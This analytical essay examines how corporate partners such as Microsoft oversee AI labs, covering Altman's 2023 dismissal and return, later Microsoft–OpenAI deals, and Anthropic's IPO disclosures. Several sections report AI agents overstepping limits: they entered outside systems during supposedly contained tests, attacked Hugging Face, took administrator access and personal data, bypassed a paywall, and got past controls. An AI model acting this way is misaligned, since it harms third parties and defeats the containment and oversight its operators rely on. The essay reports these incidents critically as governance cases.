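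Schuett thinks internal auditors could give a lab's directors a more accurate picture of its risks and be a contact point for whistleblowers. A partner with decades of experience could help a lab set this up. But Schuett also warns that auditors slow work down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad safety practices. An accountant from a cloud company may not recognise a dangerous test result.

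Published safety frameworks allow a rough comparison between established companies and newer AI labs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all scored lower than Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

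Seven of the twelve companies got no credit for involving internal auditors. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25%. The other eight, including Google, Meta and Amazon, scored zero.

These scores probably understate what the large companies do, because the study measured written commitments rather than behaviour. Google and Amazon have internal auditors whether or not their AI frameworks mention them. Anthropic's score may also partly reflect a willingness to write long documents. Even so, if an established company's compliance system made its AI work safer, the company would probably explain how in its AI framework.

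The study also found that several companies judge their risks relative to their competitors'. This could weaken everyone's standards, since each company can relax when another does. A corporate partner with stakes in several labs might be well placed to prevent this, but it also competes with them.

Laws now give the frameworks some force. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes, so the fine matters mainly because of the bad publicity it would bring.

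### AI agents that entered other people's systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with access to other software. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside computer systems without authorization during tests the labs thought they had contained. Breaking into someone else's system is generally illegal, so these incidents are a good way to check whether a partner's compliance staff notice a problem at a lab.

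OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to keep those agents isolated.

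On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The first breaches dated from April. The disclosure came ten days after OpenAI said its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its records for similar problems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

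Anthropic gave further details in its October prospectus. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four models had reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model gained administrator access to an outside company's system, changed its settings and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic said that an error during tests with an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet, contrary to instructions. It also said it had notified everyone affected.

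The NDTV article calls these failures previously undisclosed. But the number of models matches the number in the July and September incidents, so the prospectus may mostly have added detail about those incidents rather than disclosed new ones.

Hugging Face was the first to report the break-in there, and the public learned of it within a week. To its credit, Anthropic told its victims itself, but more than three months passed between the first breach and the public disclosure. It isn't clear how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed.

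OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Both labs presented these as their own decisions. Microsoft, Amazon and Google don't seem to have claimed any part in finding the breaches or stopping the work.

The partners may have pressed the labs privately. Anthropic's partners in particular had reason to worry, because Anthropic was about to sell shares. But a cloud company normally can't see what a customer's software is doing, and customers would object if it looked. It therefore learns of a breach when the lab or the victim tells it. By then it is too late to prevent the incident, though the company can still usefully ask for better safeguards.

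For the same reason, these cases show that a partner needs to do more than supply computing power to catch this kind of problem, not that partners are careless. A partner could ask for the right to inspect test records, or require the lab to report any unauthorized access within a day or two. It could add either condition to an agreement that already ties its money to revenue or computing capacity.

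### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic's stock-market listing created a different kind of pressure, because people who buy shares in a US public offering can sue if the prospectus contains an important false statement or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. The company is liable even if the mistake was honest. Its directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can avoid liability for most of the document only if they investigated properly.

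If Anthropic had hidden a serious problem and its shares fell from $83 to $60 when investors found out, buyers could claim up to $23 a share. On the 980 million shares it sold, that comes to about $22.5 billion, or 15 times what it agreed to pay the authors.

Unlike Amazon and Google when they invested, the underwriters therefore had a legal reason to worry about what Anthropic told other people. A partner does due diligence to protect its own money and can keep the results secret. Underwriters also have to ask whether the prospectus would mislead a stranger who read it.

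Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October. It contained about 94 pages of risk factors, more than the confidential draft, according to NDTV. Lawyers and regulators may have asked for the additions, or events since the draft may have prompted them. The day before the public filing, Anthropic announced that Claude had bypassed a paywall and collected voter counts from the US state of Georgia without permission. The data were public totals, so the harm was small, but the timing suggests Anthropic wanted to disclose the incident before the filing.

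Anthropic also revealed that it had delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month because it wanted better protection against theft of its intellectual property and the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run a copy of it. The pause is evidence of caution because it risked delaying revenue. But stolen weights would also hurt Anthropic's shareholders, so the pause served both safety and profit. Securities law did not require the pause, only that Anthropic not mislead investors about the risks to its business.

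In its prospectus, Anthropic also described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warned that they could see its prices and commercial terms, the Hindustan Times reported. A partner has little reason to publicise such a conflict of interest.

Some disclosures are less informative. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports Anthropic's warning that its technology could threaten humanity's existence. Such a broad warning helps protect the company from lawsuits, but readers learn little from it about the company's conduct. The account of the four models is much more useful because readers can compare it with what Anthropic said in July and September.

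Disclosure also came months after the breaches, and Anthropic did not name the outside companies involved. Securities law protects people who buy shares, so a company can leave out a harm to the public if it would not matter to a reasonable investor. A lab that never sells shares to the public does not have to publish a prospectus.

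## What did Microsoft do when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman?

A partner's influence on a lab is easiest to judge when the lab does something the partner dislikes, as OpenAI's board did on Friday 17 November 2023 when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and then to all of OpenAI's employees. By Tuesday night Altman had his post back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

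### A board that needed nobody's permission

At the start of that month, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI had six members. CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's competition regulator, lists Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever as the three who worked at OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Confino's *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (2023) explained that the board needed no one else's approval to dismiss Altman. But a majority of six is four, so the three members from outside the company needed Sutskever's vote.

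Microsoft had no seat or vote on the OpenAI non-profit's board, partly through its own choice. The CMA found that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI gave it the right to appoint a director to the board. Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreement didn't include it. A Microsoft director might not have helped much, because the four directors who planned the dismissal didn't tell Altman, who sat on the board with them, and would probably have kept the plan from an ally of his as well.

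Microsoft could veto what its contract called "Major Decisions", but choosing the chief executive was the board's job. Major Decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. An OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, gives changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution as examples.

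The directors had been unhappy with Altman for some time. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had thought about his concerns about Altman for around a year. At the other directors' request, Sutskever wrote a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was bad for developing AI safely. The directors relied partly on this report when they voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra.

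In a May 2024 interview, Toner said Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright, Fortune (2024) reported. For example, she said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. The interview is transcribed in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*.

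Altman disputes the importance of the ChatGPT example. He described the launch as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the launch. McCauley testified that she found it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing.

The public heard almost none of this at the time. OpenAI (2023) announced only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job.

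### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday night, the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. She called Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that she sounded as if a truck had run her over. Her call was the only warning Microsoft got, even though it had a contractual right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI.

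The board told Altman of his dismissal at noon, California time, and published the news immediately. It also removed Brockman as a director. Within hours, he and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, resigned from the company. In public, Nadella said that Microsoft remained committed "to Mira and the team".

At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". Almost thirteen hours later, when Altman had been out of his job for about 32 hours, Nadella sent him a plan from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft would fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

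OpenAI's staff had begun to rebel without Microsoft's help. That weekend, Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. In the same statement, he said he looked forward to working with Shear.

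On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a public letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and then stepped down. Nearly all of the roughly 800 employees eventually signed, according to Good Morning America. On Tuesday morning, Scott publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

OpenAI announced a settlement at about ten that night. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

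Meyer (2023) wrote on Wednesday in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that "the money won". He pointed out that competition regulators might have seen it as a merger if Microsoft had hired OpenAI's whole staff. Altman's return kept the team together and spared Microsoft that risk.

### What the trial of Musk v. OpenAI added

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a profit-making business and that Microsoft had helped them. Many of the texts and emails quoted above come from that case. They are good evidence of what people wrote at the time, but GeekWire notes that Musk's side selected the exhibits to support its claims. Because Musk sued Microsoft but not OpenAI's venture investors, the record may exaggerate Microsoft's role.

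Nadella testified on 11 May 2026 that the dismissal had surprised him and that a director should have contacted OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner" beforehand. He called the board's handling of it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He said he still had no clear explanation from the directors and thought jealousy might have played a part.

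Nadella said in a deposition that hiring OpenAI's staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors. In court he mentioned Google and xAI.

He confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had not yet earned. That was roughly $31 million for each of about 800 staff, and nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI over four years.

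A memo from January 2023 helps explain why Microsoft was willing to consider spending so much. In it, Smith told Microsoft's directors that the company could make $92 billion from its $13 billion investment, about seven times its money. OpenAI capped its investors' profits, with the rest going to the non-profit, so the $92 billion is better understood as Microsoft's cap than as a forecast. The cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025 and would have reached $191 billion after four increases. Nadella replied that Microsoft could just as easily have made nothing, GeekWire reported.

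The evidence most awkward for Microsoft was messages from Tuesday 21 November in which Altman asked the company's executives about possible directors. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports the names, which the court had kept secret. Nadella and Scott opposed Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Scott suggested the investor Bing Gordon, but Nadella objected to his 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella admitted in court that he opposed both candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

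The messages don't quite support what Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters, that a profit-making corporation was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". Smith thought Summers was "too risky", but Summers joined the board after Altman said he could accept him and Nadella asked for his phone number. Microsoft's executives also suggested at least ten people to whom none of them objected, but only one of those, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, ever joined.

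Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. Taylor said that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors. But those directors were negotiating with Altman, who was asking Microsoft whom it could "live with". So Microsoft probably could keep out someone it strongly opposed, though it couldn't fill the board with its own choices.

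The trial didn't decide any of this, because the nine jurors unanimously found on 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been prepared "to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

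The jury therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its non-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. eWeek's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit After Jury Says He Sued ‘Too Late’* reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said he would appeal, on the grounds that a continuing pattern of wrongdoing should extend the deadline.

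### Who made the directors give way?

The staff had been about to sell shares at a price that would have made some key employees' holdings worth over $10 million. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft swallows OpenAI's core team*, written during the crisis, assumed the sale would no longer happen. Money was probably not the staff's only reason for wanting Altman back.

A threat to resign is more convincing if the person would lose little by carrying it out. An engineer with $5 million of OpenAI shares who left for a start-up would give up most of that money for shares that might never be worth anything. If the same engineer joined Microsoft and it matched the $5 million, the engineer would lose almost nothing. Microsoft's licence and computers would also have let the staff carry on with much the same work. Google could have offered the money and the computers, but not the licence.

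Toner testified that Microsoft's offer affected the board's decision. It "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the non-profit's mission, she said, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). She said it also made the employees' threats much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner was on the losing side and may prefer to blame a powerful company, but Altman's account fits hers. According to OpenAI, he thanked Microsoft's executives on 29 November because they "were ready to welcome all of us if we couldn't achieve our primary goal". This fallback strengthened his bargaining position.

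Sutskever put more weight on the staff. He testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary". That fear would have been reasonable even if Microsoft had done nothing, since senior people were resigning by Friday night.

There is much less evidence about the other investors. TIME lists venture capitalists alongside Microsoft and the staff as sources of pressure on the board. Like Microsoft, they had no say in who ran the non-profit. They could have worsened the directors' position by refusing to buy the staff's shares or to fund OpenAI again. But unlike Microsoft, none of them could have hired 800 people by the end of the week.

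The CMA spent 15 months examining Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI and reviewed both companies' internal documents. It decided that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Its conclusion about Altman's return, quoted in Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?*, was that Microsoft had been an "influential actor, rather than driver of these events". The regulator was applying a legal test for mergers, not asking whether Altman would have returned without Microsoft.

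If the staff had not revolted, Microsoft would have gained two executives and perhaps a few researchers, and OpenAI could have continued under Shear. The directors would still have faced a revolt without Microsoft's offer, but employees would have had to find other jobs and give up more money, and the directors might have had a few weeks to explain themselves. The revolt was probably essential to Altman's return, and Microsoft's offer probably explains why his return took only five days.

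By the test of power, reason and record, Microsoft had the power to help reverse a board decision and now has a record of using it. But its reasons for acting did not depend on whether the decision was bad. Microsoft drew up the papers for its subsidiary before it knew what Altman was supposed to have done. It would have had the same $13 billion to protect, and the same fear of losing the staff to Google, even if every accusation against him had been true.

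### Were the directors wrong?

The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The findings are slightly more favorable to the old directors than Nadella's description was.

WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement accurately described their decision and their reasons. It also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion" after a breakdown of trust with Altman. But they had hurried, without giving notice to important stakeholders, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize OpenAI.

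WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a fairly weak defence of Altman, because a board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if it doesn't have to. The finding would matter more if the directors had claimed they had no choice.

According to the summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. Sutskever's report did include complaints about safety, but the two are compatible if the directors worried less about any particular product than about whether they could believe what Altman told them. A board can't oversee safety, or anything else, very well if it can't rely on its chief executive for information.

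OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Taylor and Summers, who made up the committee that chose the firm, had both joined the board as part of the deal that restored Altman, so a finding that he should have stayed dismissed would have embarrassed them. The summary may still be right, but outsiders can't check it against the evidence.

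### A repair or a removal

The case for Microsoft is that an experienced partner repaired the mistake of a small, poorly prepared board. The directors gave Murati less than a day to prepare and seem to have had no plan for keeping the staff. OpenAI had three chief executives in the five days before Altman returned, and Sutskever soon regretted the result. Microsoft kept the team together and reassured customers. OpenAI then enlarged its board, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These changes are sensible, and the conflict-of-interest policy is relevant to Toner's complaint about the Startup Fund.

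But if the fault was a rushed procedure, the obvious repair was to suspend the decision, investigate, hear Altman's side, and then vote again. Microsoft instead backed him from the start, and WilmerHale's inquiry began after he had returned to work. A wish to repair the procedure doesn't explain Microsoft's choice of directors either. Musk's lawyers asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. He said he didn't think safety was the problem and that he wanted a board mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Opposing Greene and Gordon because of their links to Google and Amazon protected Microsoft's business, whether or not it helped OpenAI's mission.

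Critics of Microsoft think it removed the only body that had tried to restrain a founder. The campaign group Article 19 (2024) told the CMA that Microsoft's job offers had "effectively forced the OpenAI board to back down". Only the board could dismiss Altman, and within five days most of the directors who had voted to do so were leaving. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when the new directors expressed full confidence in him.

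This view does not easily explain why staff were threatening to resign before Microsoft made them any offer. It also overstates how favourable the settlement was to Altman. He came back without a board seat, accepted an investigation, and had to work under D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, and Summers, whom Microsoft distrusted. The non-profit's board kept its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it lost most of the directors who had been willing to use that power, and their successors knew how the last attempt had ended.

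The two accounts agree on more than their supporters tend to admit, since the directors may well have had good reasons to distrust Altman and still have handled the dismissal badly. A partner concerned about both Altman's trustworthiness and the board's handling of the dismissal could have pressed for a proper inquiry and promised to keep supplying OpenAI while Murati or Shear ran the company. Microsoft did say publicly that it was committed to Murati and later to Shear, but it made success much harder for either of them by offering Altman a rival laboratory the same weekend.

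### The observer seat

OpenAI let Microsoft appoint a non-voting observer to its board after the crisis, which addressed Nadella's complaint that nobody had warned him. Altman and Microsoft had both wanted seats on the enlarged board, according to reports that Meyer cited on 22 November. But a week later, Meyer wrote in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would have one.

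Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024, after about eight months. It told OpenAI in a letter that the role had given it insight into the board's work "without compromising its independence", and that it was now confident in the company's direction. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out that leaving also removed a possible problem with competition regulators. By then, the CMA was already conducting an investigation prompted by Microsoft's part in Altman's return.

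Apple, which had just agreed to build ChatGPT into its devices, had been expected to get a board observer too. OpenAI decided to have no observers and said it would find another way to keep its partners and investors informed. Microsoft again had no formal place in the boardroom, although Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, was now a director.

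## How has Microsoft used its leverage over OpenAI since 2024?

Microsoft no longer had an observer on OpenAI's board, but OpenAI still needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* says that OpenAI would have lost as much as $10 billion if it hadn't completed the change by the end of 2025. Microsoft could therefore ask for a lot, so the terms it obtained are good evidence of what it cared about.

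### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) published almost identical accounts of the agreement on 28 October. Microsoft would own about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. Its right to OpenAI's research, the confidential methods used to develop the models, would last through 2030 but could end sooner if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Until OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's rights would be exclusive, and developers would mostly have to use Azure to connect their software to OpenAI's models.

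In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and let OpenAI develop some products with other companies. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models had to stay under a size limit. The limit was far above the largest systems of the time, so it had little effect at first.

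OpenAI could also publish the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria", which neither company explained. If the criteria exclude the most capable models, they might prevent some misuse, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Such criteria would also stop OpenAI from giving away technology that Microsoft had paid for the right to sell.

Nadella's main complaint in 2023 was that nobody had warned him of Altman's dismissal. The published terms don't entitle Microsoft to advance notice of such decisions or give it any say in who runs OpenAI. Microsoft may have obtained such a right privately, but it evidently didn't demand a board seat as a condition of agreeing to the restructuring.

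### How the expert panel worked

Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The worry was reasonable because "AGI" is a vague term and a lot of money depended on the declaration. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the figure. If OpenAI's annual revenue were $50 billion, ending those payments would save it $10 billion a year.

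Under the new agreement, OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. If the panel agreed, OpenAI would no longer have to share new revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's research methods. Whatever the panel decided, Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI.

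The panel was a real limit on a board that had previously answered to nobody on this question. Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for reaching it, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. With billions of dollars depending on the definition, it was probably sensible to let a third party decide.

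But the panel mainly protected Microsoft, because it guarded only against a premature declaration of AGI. Under the published terms, it had no power to act if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it. Even a verified declaration wouldn't have required OpenAI to stop training the model or delay its release. The Decoder pointed out that the companies hadn't said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, so outsiders couldn't judge how independent it was.

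The licence extension probably reduced the board's power more than the expert panel did. The board could once have kept AGI from Microsoft by declaring that OpenAI had achieved it. After October 2025, Microsoft would have kept its licence to the models even if the whole panel had agreed with the board.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's restructuring also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where the non-profit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Both supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned on the restructuring, OpenAI originally proposed an ordinary public benefit corporation and a separate non-profit with no explicit connection to AI safety. After the attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control.

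In October 2025, the Delaware and California attorneys general conditionally agreed not to object to OpenAI's revised recapitalization plan. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists Delaware's conditions, and the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025) contains California's. The table compares the main conditions with Microsoft's terms from the same month. In the table, "the company" means the new public benefit corporation.

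| Type of term | Microsoft | Attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | About 27% of the company | OpenAI keeps its headquarters in California |
| Commercial | Licence to models and products through 2032, and to research methods until 2030 or verified AGI | The non-profit can use the company's technology and staff without paying |
| Commercial | $250bn of additional Azure purchases | None |
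| Commercial | A share of OpenAI's revenue until verified AGI | None |
| Safety | Unspecified "safety guardrails" for models built after AGI | The non-profit's safety committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow |
| Safety | None | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission |
| Governance | A panel verifies any declaration of AGI | The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them |
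| Governance | None | The safety committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings |
| Governance | None | California gets 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to a change of control |

The safety committee's authority is the most important item in the table. If tests put a new model just below the risk level at which OpenAI's rules require more safeguards, the company could release it under those rules, but the committee could still stop the release. The directors could not consider the lost revenue in their decision. Microsoft's published terms contain nothing comparable.

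OpenAI's non-profit board set out the committee's authority in September 2024. The attorneys general later made that authority harder to take away by requiring a contract between the non-profit and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety matters. OpenAI also has to tell California before making any material change to the committee's authority.

These conditions have weaknesses. All but the committee's chair and at least one other director can sit on both boards, so many of the non-profit's directors may be supervising themselves. OpenAI had a year to find the second director, and may have met that deadline when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the non-profit's board in September 2026. The committee's power is clearest over releases, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

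Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably did so when it dismissed Altman, but it had to reverse that decision within days, so Weissman's doubt is reasonable.

When Microsoft had its best opportunity to demand better safeguards from OpenAI, nearly everything it is known to have obtained was commercial. Supporters of corporate partners, by contrast, expect a partner to demand such safeguards for its own sake. Microsoft may have thought that public officials were handling safety, or that the safety board it had run with OpenAI since 2021 was enough. It is also unsurprising that a company asked for money while officials asked for public protections. California's attorney general served a local interest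 as well, by getting OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state.

The attorneys general also have a better record than Microsoft of checking OpenAI, since OpenAI publicly dropped its original plan after they objected. There's no comparable sign that Microsoft made OpenAI abandon a plan because it was bad for the public.

### The April 2026 amendment

Microsoft's clearest public dispute with OpenAI after the restructuring was about Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use a large amount of computing capacity based on Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted that it might challenge the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

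On 27 February, Microsoft and OpenAI eased this tension with a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026). They said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and that Azure would host the basic developer connections to OpenAI's models, even those that came from a partnership with Amazon. They also said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed.

Two months later, the companies changed most of this. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud, although they would normally launch on Azure first. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and the payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop sharing revenue with OpenAI.

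Microsoft remained a major shareholder, though its stake had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The April announcement didn't mention the $250 billion Azure commitment, and there is no sign that OpenAI has been released from it.

It is less clear whether the expert panel still has a role, because Microsoft mentioned neither the panel nor AGI in April. The programmer Willison (2026) concluded, "as far as I can tell", that the AGI clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft also thought it had gone. Both relied on the phrase about technology progress, which applies only to the revenue share. The panel could therefore still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods by verifying AGI before the end of 2030. But it no longer decides when the revenue-share payments end, and Microsoft no longer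 has any exclusive rights that the panel's decision could end.

The panel had its full role for only six months, and there's no public sign that it ever met. Microsoft seems to have been content for the panel to lose most of that role once OpenAI's payments no longer depended on AGI. A partner that valued the panel as a restraint on OpenAI's board would have had reason to keep it and publish its rules.

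### Microsoft's alternatives to OpenAI

A threat to stop working with a lab is more believable if the partner can get good models elsewhere. Microsoft had few alternatives of its own in 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI business, told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft had given up the right to build AGI in exchange for access to OpenAI's latest models. It regained that right in the October agreement, according to CNews' *Microsoft пообещала прекратить разработку сверхинтеллекта, если он станет угрозой для человечества* (2025).

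Microsoft told investors in spring 2026 that its own models were generating images in Bing and PowerPoint, and that it was working to use another to transcribe speech in Teams. These models do useful work, but they don't replace a frontier model. Microsoft was also still adapting OpenAI's technology to reduce the cost of its products.

Anthropic gives Microsoft a stronger alternative to OpenAI. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic. If a customer moves from OpenAI's models to Claude on Azure, Microsoft can keep much of the business.

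Having several model suppliers could make Microsoft a better check on OpenAI, because it could use other models if it rejected a dangerous one or waited for OpenAI to fix it. It could also make Microsoft less interested in how OpenAI is run.

Carrying out a threat to stop working with OpenAI would also cost Microsoft more than in 2023. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. That was about two-thirds more than the quarterly average over the previous year. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September. Cutting off OpenAI over a governance dispute would be very expensive, even if Microsoft had many other models to sell.

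### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and in late September it said it would pause training of its most capable models, after its agents got past its controls. Microsoft doesn't seem to have publicly asked for either pause or commented directly on them. It doesn't seem to have complained either, although a long pause could reduce what OpenAI spends on Azure.

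Nadella did support slower development in general. On 13 September he welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the use of embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a lab (Raj 2026, *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*). But Altman had agreed to both the day before, in response to an essay by Dario Amodei. Nadella's support therefore didn't lead to that agreement, though it may have made it easier for OpenAI to keep.

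His second post, on 10 October, was more specific. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports that he told companies to assume a model "is compromised and contain it from the start". He said an authorised person should always be able to shut a model down mid-task, and called for independent audits and disclosure of major failures.

This is good advice, and some of it would be even more useful as a condition of doing business with OpenAI. Before offering a new model on Azure, Microsoft could ask OpenAI to accept independent audits or to agree to report every serious breach within a day. Microsoft hasn't announced any such condition. Nadella also warned customers against relying on a single model, which is in Microsoft's commercial interest because it sells models from many developers.

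Microsoft was more definite about its own models. Its researchers wrote in principles published on 14 September that these models should not deceive users or be engineered to escape human control. Suleyman had promised the previous December that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might get out of control, but neither his promise nor the principles cover OpenAI.

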